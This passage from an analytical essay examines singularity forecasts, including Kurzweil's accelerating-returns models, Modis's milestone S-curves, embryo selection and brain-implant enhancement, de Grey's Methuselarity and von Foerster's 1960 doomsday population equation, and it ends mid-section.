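Each method eventually reaches a limit, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over. Computing has gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a market in portable radios. As a method matures, research money moves to its possible successors, and the next S-curve begins before the current one has flattened.

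A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each successor arrives on time and brings gains as large as before. Suppose each method improves computing a thousandfold in twenty years and then stops. If the next method takes over immediately, performance doubles about every two years. If every successor comes ten years late, the doubling time rises to about three years, and if one never comes, growth ends. Early investment explains why people look for a successor, but not why one should always exist. Five successive methods are decent evidence that the pattern holds in computing, but much weaker evidence for a law about all technology.

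### One process from cells to computers

Kurzweil applies the same law to biology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but DNA then provided a record of what worked, so later evolution could build on earlier results. New animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* within hundreds of thousands. After that, the fastest changes were in tools rather than genes. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, the printing press about a century, and the World Wide Web only a few years.

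In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides this history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The singularity begins with the fifth. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before. For example, brains evolved through DNA, and humans used their brains to invent technology. The pace differs greatly between epochs. By his figures, the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers double their capacity roughly every year.

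The single process is hard to define. Kurzweil describes it as an increase in "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, such as an animal's survival. He adds that order can increase while complexity falls, as when one simple theory replaces several complicated ones. But he offers no unit for comparing the order in a bacterium with the order in a telephone. In practice, the claim that biology and technology lie on one curve rests on the dates of major events and the gaps between them.

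Kurzweil also uses the law to derive his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade and counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. Either way, the century would see roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, provided that years of progress can be added up.

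### A double exponential

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model of computing. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the knowledge of how to build computers, and N is yearly spending on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do, which is N times V. Combining the constants into one, k, gives

W′ = kNW

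If spending stays constant at N = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth at the rate k. Kurzweil lets spending grow exponentially too, so that N = e^(rt). The growth rate of knowledge is then ke^(rt), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from year 0 to year t gives the logarithm of W, and so

W(t) = W₀ exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. With W₀ = 1, k = 2% and r = 5%, knowledge grows by 2% a year at first, 24% a year after fifty years and nearly 300% a year after a hundred. W is about 88 in year 50 and about 4 × 10²⁵ in year 100. It remains finite at every date, whereas the hyperbolic curve with φ = 2 and the same starting rate becomes infinite in year 50.

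Kurzweil's printed solution instead simplifies to exp(ct²), whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage. It is not a double exponential and does not solve his own equation, an error Sandberg repeats.

Kurzweil writes that the growth rates "will still be finite" and that the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

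Sandberg asks why spending on computing should grow at a steady rate regardless of what people learn about computers. If better knowledge makes the economy richer, some of the extra wealth should go into computing. Suppose spending (N) grows as W^0.1, where W is knowledge, so that a thousandfold gain in knowledge doubles spending. The model becomes W′ = kW^1.1, which is hyperbolic, and with k = 2%, W reaches infinity in year 500.

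Kurzweil's law, as he states it in words, seems to require such feedback, since it claims that resources flow to whatever becomes more effective. His equations leave this feedback out. Whether feedback produces a finite-time singularity depends on how strong it is. If N equals 1 + log W, the result is Moravec's double exponential, which stays finite, so Sandberg's claim that any positive feedback would produce a finite-time singularity is too strong.

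Kurzweil defended this weaker kind of feedback in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He argued that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n rather than n². This is a reasonable guess about networks, but it is less clear that it holds for research. Kurzweil ruled out faster growth partly because he found infinite information implausible.

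### What has happened to the price of computing?

For actual computers, Kurzweil fitted a separate formula to twentieth-century data, and this one is a true double exponential. The logarithm (base 10) of the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. Its values show how fast his acceleration is:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
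| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Even in 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity, computing would take eight months to double. That is fast, but people have already lived with a doubling time of about a year, so the curve alone hardly looks like a rupture. For Kurzweil, the rupture comes from what the computers would do. He imagines scientists who think a million times faster than today's and so make a century of progress in an hour. This is the intelligence explosion again, and without it his curve leads only to very cheap computing.

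Kurzweil predicted from the formula that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 7 × 10¹⁴ in the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 240 for 32-bit arithmetic and about 30 for the less precise kind.

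If computing doubled every year, these gaps would amount to a delay of eight or five years, which is fairly good for a forecast made two decades earlier. The predicted acceleration was less accurate. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card represents a doubling every 15 to 18 months, but the formula predicted that the doubling time would fall from 14 months to 11. One product is a crude test, and comparing a graphics card with the general-purpose computers of 2000 probably overstates recent growth. Still, the price of computing seems to have kept falling exponentially without the predicted increase in the rate of decline. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, nevertheless keeps the law of accelerating returns and the date of 2045.

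### Modis's S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, looked at the whole of history and found that the acceleration was about to end. In 2002 he combined thirteen lists of major events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in 2022) reproduces the list and tests the forecasts based on it.

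Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the time until the next. The industrial revolution came 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, cars and aeroplanes, so it gets a value of 1/123. That cluster gets 1/50, because nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA came 50 years later. These get 1/45, because the internet came 45 years after them.

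Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to these scores, representing the growth rate of an S-curve. He measures time by milestone number instead of by year because the early milestones are billions of years apart. The S-curve reaches 50.1% of its final height, roughly its midpoint, in about 1990. Modis summed up this position in 2002 as "we are sitting on top of the world". On this definition, the singularity is the inflexion point, when change is fastest, and it has already arrived or passed.

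An exponential curve fits the same scores about as well, except that it overestimates the last one. The only evidence for a turning point is therefore the 45-year gap before the internet. Kurzweil's chart of major events lists the personal computer as a separate event. Adding it to Modis's list at around 1977 makes the last gaps 123, 50, 27 and 18 years, and the slowdown disappears.

Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline. He argues that complexity in the world rises and then falls as disorder increases, as it does when cream mixes into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream rests on top, full of complicated swirls when half mixed, and simple again when fully mixed. But a cup of coffee left to itself is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the sun, and Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open system. Even if its complexity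 must eventually fall, the analogy is no reason to place the peak in our lifetimes.

### The quarrel over the same data

Kurzweil used Modis's data to reach the opposite conclusion. His charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next event, on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration.

The straight line implies that the chart is hyperbolic, which is more than he claims for it. The first cells with a nucleus appeared about two billion years after life began, roughly half the time between the origin of life and now. The web came fourteen years after the personal computer, about half the time between the personal computer and his book. If every gap is half the remaining time, infinitely many events fit in before the present, so the chart has a finite-time singularity at the date from which it counts backwards.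 A similar chart drawn in 1900 would have placed the singularity in 1900.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that his data could not support this conclusion. Only one list, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied another without dates, which Modis added himself. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil then counted the average of thirteen of these lists as a further list and claimed fifteen independent sources. These serious faults weaken Modis's S-curve as much as Kurzweil's line.

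Modis also criticized the idea of a "knee", the point at which Kurzweil thinks an exponential turns explosive. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no such point. In one of Modis's examples, the knee appears at time 70 on one graph and at time 7 on another that differs only in vertical scale.

Yet Modis bases a forecast on the knee. In three cases (world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip), he judges that growth began to look explosive at between 3% and 28% of its final ceiling. He concludes that less than a hundredfold increase remains after any knee. His later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, reduces this to about tenfold. A rule about a point that nobody can define is not much use, and this one has failed for computing. Kurzweil thought the knee was close in the early 2000s, and a dollar now buys more than ten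 thousand times as much computing power as it did then.

The two curves did make different forecasts for the milestones after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit | S-curve refitted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023, the arrival of AI |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
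| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

In 2022 Modis pointed out that the exponential forecast had predicted five milestones by 2021 and that he saw none. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone on a par with the internet. It arrived a year after his 2022 observation, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential predicted, so neither forecast was good. The exponential's prediction of ever shorter gaps between milestones failed badly, unless one counts events that Modis leaves out.

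Modis's new fit starts with the domestication of fire and peaks near AI, whereas his old one peaked near the internet. He takes this as support for his original conclusion. But a peak that shifts to stay near the time of writing is a reason for suspicion, and Kurzweil's straight line, which always ends at the present, has the same weakness.

### Why recent events crowd the lists

People know and care more about recent events than older ones. Suppose history had always changed at the same pace, and a historian picked three turning points from the last 10 to 100 years, three from the last 100 to 1,000, and three from the last 1,000 to 10,000. Turning points on the list would be a hundred times as frequent in the latest period as in the earliest. They would lie near a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic scales, but the acceleration would come entirely from how the historian chose them.

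Modis raises this objection against his own work. A woman told him he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He writes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. Von Neumann said that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and Modis even takes the word "appearance" as a hint that the singularity is an illusion.

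Modis answers that the greatest events are not forgotten, and that his curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten one. This makes forgetting less of a concern, but recent events may still be overrated, because nobody in 2025 could know whether the AI of 2023 would look as important in five centuries as the printing press does now. The sources are also no more independent than before. Of the four main lists behind the new fit, one is partly Modis's own, and another was generated by ChatGPT and corrected by him.

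Many curves will fit points that are so few and so freely chosen. Sandberg collects several. Gerald Hawkins dated fundamental changes in human thought with a formula based on five data points, in which each gap is a quarter of the one before. It predicts the next change for late 2021, another for 2045, and infinitely many by 2053. D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics into subfields and found an S-curve with its middle in 1925, which would put the singularity of physics a century in the past. Robert Aunger studied how societies and organisms control energy and found that transitions had stopped getting shorter in the last hundred years. Computing prices are better evidence than these lists because people recorded them at the time rather than choosing them afterwards for their importance, but they cover only one technology and little more than a century.

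## Is it a change in human biology?

Kurzweil's history of acceleration starts with living cells and leads to people who have merged with their machines. Other writers bring biology in elsewhere, and they may be making any of three claims:

- *Biology as the route:* people with enhanced brains cause the break, as self-improving machines do in Good's account.
- *Biology as the outcome:* people come out of the break as something else, for instance part machine, or free of ageing.
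- *Biology as the comparison:* the break is as large as a major event in the history of life.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge counts biological improvement of the brain among the routes to superhuman intelligence. The best outcome he can imagine is "that humans themselves would become their own successors". He also calls the coming change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth".

None of these claims implies another. Vinge's comparison might still be apt if AI took over all research and left every human body unchanged. Medicine that stopped ageing but did nothing for intelligence would change human biology profoundly without creating the superhuman minds that Vinge considers essential.

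The comparison makes a poor definition because it gives the size of the break but not its cause or speed. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for more than nine-tenths of that time nobody farmed, so its rise would have looked gradual to anyone living through it. The comparison does hint at how such a break could happen. The philosopher David Pearce remarks in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that only a handful of genes separate us from our ancestors on the African savannah. If he is right, small changes to a brain can have enormous consequences.

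### Vinge's easier road

Vinge calls the human route intelligence amplification, which includes working closely with computers as well as changing the brain. He thinks it is very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. With pure AI, we would first have to find out what we are and then build a machine that is all of that. At the time, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

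Most of the projects he proposes would not alter the body. They include better software for teams, mobile network access, and chess tournaments for partnerships of a person and a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Amplification in general has this problem, because a partnership beats the machine alone only while the person contributes something the machine lacks.

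Vinge also considers direct links to the brain. Even a connection of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A plug into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggests having the electrodes in place while the brain is forming in the embryo, starting with animals.

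Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he could not. One of his reviewers warned that amplification would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one.

### Pearce's biohackers

Pearce wants people to drive an intelligence explosion of their own, but he does not expect designer babies to produce it. Parents who choose their children's genes would raise intelligence over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he considers momentous, "but not a Biosingularity".

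Pearce's explosion begins when adults edit the genes in their own bodies. A "biohacker" picks a promising change, tests it in computer simulations with the help of narrow AI, adjusts it and then inserts it. Now slightly smarter, the biohacker looks for the next change. Drugs cannot sustain this loop because, unlike genetic changes, they wear off and their benefits do not build up. Pearce imagines people eventually growing extra neurons and reshaping their skulls to hold them.

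Pearce illustrates the difficulties with the "Doogie" mice of 1999. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seem to have been more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment could add a pain-dulling variant of a second gene. Pearce admits that such corrections "soon snowball", and he would leave them to powerful software.

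The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose reply appears with the chapter, thinks snowballing side effects would defeat the biohackers. He recalls that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligent robots in layers, finishing each simple behaviour before adding the next. The second layer disturbed the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the original work. Biohackers might likewise end up spending all their time undoing the consequences of earlier edits. They would also need a simulator that can show how an edited person will turn out, and Nourbakhsh argues that building one would require a discontinuity in computing.

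I think Nourbakhsh's objection succeeds, partly because of what Pearce concedes elsewhere. Pearce says that randomised trials of genetic enhancement would take decades, since people live so long, and may be impossible anyway because nearly everyone's genome is unique. Simulation therefore has to replace the trials, but nothing available in 2026 comes close to predicting how an edited brain would think.

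Pearce is wary of the word "singularity". He fears that people use it to turn their ignorance into an ill-defined apocalypse, and he asks whether the birth of language or an LSD trip would count as one. His goal, which he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, also differs from Vinge's. It includes empathy and the ability to explore unfamiliar states of consciousness, as well as the mathematical and verbal skills that IQ tests measure. He argues that ordinary digital computers can't achieve full-spectrum superintelligence because they will never be conscious in any significant way, but he acknowledges that his quantum theory of the mind is not a mainstream view.

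### How much could embryo selection add?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes seriously the slower route of enhancing children. According to *SRG 4*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, he thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He still expects machines to go further and probably to get there first, partly because enhanced children need about twenty years to grow up.

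Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimate the gains. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos. It could read the DNA of each one, calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects, and implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The average gain over a random choice is roughly

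gain in IQ points = 15 × √(r²/2) × k

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of its spread. The term r² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. It is halved because siblings have only about half the genetic variation of unrelated people, as *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* explains. The last term, k, is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the average one, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

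Shulman and Bostrom assume a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos of the same couple. The formula gives this value when r² is 0.5, so they are assuming a score that explains half of all variation in IQ.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five generations in a row | Under 65 |
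| Best of 10, ten generations in a row | Under 130 |

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain in IQ. The very large figures come from repeated selection and should not be taken literally. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, so nobody knows what a score 130 points above average would mean.

Iterated embryo selection could shorten the centuries that several generations normally take. Scientists would pick the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos for the next round. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* names producing eggs and sperm as the main technical obstacle. Researchers have bred mice from stem cells, but no human child has been conceived this way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) calls the technique "in vitro eugenics".

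Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years. Uptake matters as much as genetics. If one couple in ten used selection and their children gained 5 IQ points, the average for that year's births would rise by half a point. The effect on rare talent could be larger. If everybody gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 78.

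Iterated selection could have much bigger effects, but they might not favour enhanced people over AI. *New Paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a smarter humanity may be wiser about building safe AI, or may build dangerous AI sooner.

### What later genetics did to the estimates

Everything depends on r², and later estimates have been well below one half. The table applies the formula to each of them.

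| Share of IQ variation predicted | Basis | Best of 10 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 33% | Upper bound from 2016–17 data | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| About 14% | Later upper bound | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 4.9% | Actual scores | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The 33% comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that rounds the gain to 9 points. The last two rows come from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The essay estimates that an ideal score would gain 6 points, which implies an r² of about 14%, and reports that existing scores do much worse. An IVF cycle typically produces about five viable embryos, so the right-hand column is closer to what most couples could expect.

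One reason for the decline is that a score partly measures the home a person grew up in, since parents with certain genes may also provide more schooling. Embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction does not help to choose between them. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that scores fitted to today's adults may not suit children who grow up in a different environment. Selecting for one trait can also change another. Turley and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, found that selecting for longer education would raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

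Companies have nevertheless begun to sell such predictions. By 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered IVF patients intelligence scores for their embryos. In RiotIQ's *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, a podcast interview, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly discusses how to validate the scores and how parents decide. Most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. They also consider health risks, which reduces the gain in intelligence.

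Even for disease, the evidence is modest. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined genetic scores for breast cancer. The embryo with the best score and the one that looked healthiest under standard grading typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The study advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone.

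Shulman and Bostrom's arithmetic was sound, but their headline figure for embryo selection assumed a genetic score that predicts intelligence much better than any available now. For now, selection gives a child a few IQ points at most, much less than the ordinary difference between siblings.

### Do the easy gains run out?

Hanson disagreed with Vinge, arguing that people tend to make the easiest and most valuable improvements first. Each later gain takes more work, so a smarter generation may advance no faster than the one before it. The Doogie mice are consistent with this argument, since even a single helpful change had a drawback.

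For genes, the best reply is that there is huge room for improvement. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of gene editing, compares embryo selection to flipping coins and keeping the run with the most heads. Suppose 10,000 coins stand for 10,000 gene variants with equal effects. An average run has 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50, and the best of ten runs has about 5,077. An editor who could turn over 500 tails in an average run would reach 5,500 heads, which is ten standard deviations above the average, and turning over all the tails would bring the total to a hundred standard deviations above it.

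The coin example shows that selection uses very little of the available variation, but it also makes editing look easier than it is. Some real variants have larger effects than others, so an editor would start with those, as Hanson says. Scientists often can't tell which variant causes an effect and which is merely inherited with it. The effects may also no longer add together in a genome unlike any that has existed. Hanson is therefore probably too pessimistic about how large genetic gains could be, but his objection is a good reason not to assume that equal effort will always bring equal gains.

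### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil treats new bodies and brains mainly as an outcome of accelerating technology. He expects humans to merge with machines in stages. Biotechnology will first slow disease and ageing. Robots the size of blood cells will then circulate through the body and repair it. Some will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels, exchange signals with neurons and link the cortex to computers outside the skull. *The Singularity Is Nearer* places this link in the 2030s. After that, the artificial part of a person's mind will keep improving while the biological part stays much as it was.

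This last stage could go quickly. If the artificial part began with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would match the brain in under seven years and provide 99% of total capacity in a little over thirteen. Kurzweil regards thinking mostly with hardware as a continuation of human intelligence, while Vinge is less sure. Vinge argues that a mind has to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wonders what "fellow-feeling" the enlarged mind could have for the one it started as.

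Bostrom doubts that healthy people would gain much from implants. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, so the difficulty is interpreting information rather than receiving it. A computer outside the body can give most of the same help without the risk of infection or bleeding. Kurzweil could answer that his link enlarges the cortex itself, so computers would help interpret the information. But the brain would have to learn to think with artificial tissue, which nobody has demonstrated.

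Current implants are meant instead to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first operated on a person in January 2024 and by early 2026 reported that about twenty people had its device. In a May 2024 progress report, Neuralink wrote that its first user had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using an ordinary mouse. That is remarkable for a paralysed man, but well short of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients.

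Speech implants are further along. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, recorded from 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. A computer turned his attempts to speak into text with up to 97.5% of the words correct, at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in normal conversation. Synchron's Stentrode is the device closest to Kurzweil's idea of entering through the blood vessels. It is a mesh of 16 electrodes that doctors slide into a large vein beside the motor cortex. It too reads signals for controlling a computer, and it doesn't make the user more intelligent.

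### A generation is a long time

The time each round of improvement takes can matter more than its size. Suppose enhanced people design the next enhancement, and each generation needs twenty years to grow up and do its work. They would complete five rounds in a century. Even on the extremely generous assumption that each round makes people a thousand times as capable, the total gain would be a factor of 10¹⁵, which is enormous but finite. If the gains themselves kept growing, there would still be only finitely many generations before any given date, so there could be no finite-time singularity.

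Now let each round take half as long as the one before. The first takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, 2.5 and so on, and infinitely many rounds fit into 40 years:

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40

If every round doubles ability, ability becomes infinite in year 40. But some part of each round may take a minimum amount of time. The last column shows what happens if no round can take less than six months.

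| Year | Rounds completed, 20 years each | Rounds completed, each half as long | The same, with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 35 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 39 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 2 | infinitely many | 7 |
| 60 | 3 | – | 47 |

The minimum makes no difference until year 39, and a year later it is the difference between seven rounds and infinitely many.

Even if rounds can become arbitrarily short, infinitely many of them may not fit into a finite time. If they take 20 years, then 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit. About 82 rounds fit into the first century, and only finitely many finish before any later date. The size of the gains matters too. If Hanson is right and the gains shrink fast enough, ability levels off however quickly the rounds follow each other.

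In genetic accounts, each cycle of recursive self-improvement takes at least as long as a childhood, because the enhanced children must grow up before they can do research themselves. This holds even for iterated embryo selection. Ten rounds of six months each would take only five years in the laboratory, but the scientists running them would be no smarter at the tenth round than at the first, so all ten amount to one big step. If the technique were ready in 2027, the first children it produced would turn twenty in about 2052, after the dates that Vinge and Kurzweil give for the singularity.

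If each generation takes a fixed time to raise, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, but other kinds of singularity remain possible. A single generation far more intelligent than anyone alive today would satisfy Vinge's definition, however long it took to raise. Pearce avoids the wait for children to grow up by having adults edit their own genes, but each round of edits would still need time to take effect and be tested. By his own account, a proper trial would take decades.

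Implants could improve faster, because engineers can replace software in days, although new electrodes still require surgery and practice. If Vinge is right that a really fast connection has to grow with the embryo's brain, better connections would again have to wait for a new generation. Kurzweil's merger avoids this delay by improving only the artificial part. Each round of improvement can then become as short as computer engineering allows, provided that it doesn't have to wait for a human brain to learn or decide something. In that case machines drive the acceleration, through the loops that Good and Solomonoff described. Humans still change, but as a result of the acceleration rather than as the means of achieving it.

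### The Methuselarity

Life extension does not need this speed. In *The Singularity and the Methuselarity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2009) describes a counterpart to the singularity that concerns ageing rather than intelligence. He named it the Methuselarity after Methuselah, who lived for 969 years in the Bible. De Grey sees ageing as the build-up of many kinds of damage in cells and tissues, and expects medicine to learn to repair a few kinds at a time. Longevity escape velocity is the minimum rate of medical progress needed to stop a person's risk of dying from age-related causes from rising. The Methuselarity is the point when progress first reaches this rate, after which the required rate falls.

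A simplified example shows why it falls. Take a woman who could survive another forty years of ageing at today's rate. After 10 years, treatments halve the rate at which she accumulates damage. They halve it again 15 years later, again after another 22.5 years, and so on, with each wait half as long again as the last. The damage she accumulates between improvements, measured in years of ordinary ageing, is

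10 + 7.5 + 5.6 + 4.2 + … = 40

She keeps getting closer to her limit but never reaches it, even though medical progress keeps slowing down. The infinitely many improvements can take forever here, whereas in the cycle-time example they had to fit into forty years. Only the damage has to add up to forty. Accidents and infections could still kill her, so the Methuselarity does not guarantee immortality.

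Life expectancy has not risen at anything near escape velocity, which would require a gain of at least one year for every year that passes. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) examines the longest-lived populations and the United States from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years over that period, or about 0.22 years per year, and the rise was slowing in most places. These figures can't rule out a future breakthrough, since almost none of the gain came from treatments for ageing itself, but such a breakthrough would have to depart sharply from the trend.

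The treatments are at an early stage. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, even when treatment starts in late middle age, but no drug has yet been shown to extend the lives of healthy people. Life Biosciences, an American company, announced in January 2026 that regulators had cleared a first human trial of partial reprogramming, a technique that tries to return old cells to a younger state. The trial is for people with diseases of the optic nerve and does not test whether they live longer.

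Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach escape velocity by the early 2030s. Record ages would be slow to confirm this, because nobody alive today has reached 120, and the documented record is 122, set by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. Death rates would show it sooner. An adult's risk of dying currently doubles about every eight years, but in a group that had reached escape velocity, the part of that risk due to ageing would stop rising.

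## Do records of population and output point to a singularity?

The milestones behind Kurzweil's and Modis's curves depend on judgements about which events mattered. Measuring population and economic output requires less judgement, and both have grown at an accelerating rate for most of history. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted equations to population and output figures and obtained a finite-time singularity in the twenty-first century. This kind of singularity is a break in the growth of humanity as a whole, and predicting it doesn't require identifying the invention that will cause it.

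### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Its authors were Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and they fitted this curve:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

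N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies competing for food in a bottle. Von Foerster thought people were different because they can communicate, which lets a larger population cooperate more effectively against hunger and disease and so grow at a faster rate. With the fitted numbers, yearly growth is proportional to N^2.01, almost the case φ = 2 in the equation X′ = gX^φ, so each doubling takes about half the time left before the formula gives an infinite population.

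| Start of year | Curve, billions | Actual population that year, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

A day before the curve goes to infinity, it reaches 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. Von Foerster expected technology to keep everyone fed, so he wrote that his great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

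The date has now passed. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, congratulated his readers on surviving it. The Hindustan Times piece *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna that marked the date with talks on more likely catastrophes.

It is not clear how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so he could choose the exact day for effect. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that the forecast originally had humanity "choke" to death, a less funny wording than the final one. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted to joking. His practical point was that people should lower the birth rate deliberately instead of waiting for famine to do it.

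The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objects that von Foerster picked an equation that was bound to produce a doomsday. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises his article in Arabic. He is right, because any curve of this form becomes infinite at some date, and the data only determine which one. A good fit therefore shows that population growth had accelerated, but not that it was heading for infinity.

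### Why population left the curve

The forecast looked very good for three decades. A bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the date.

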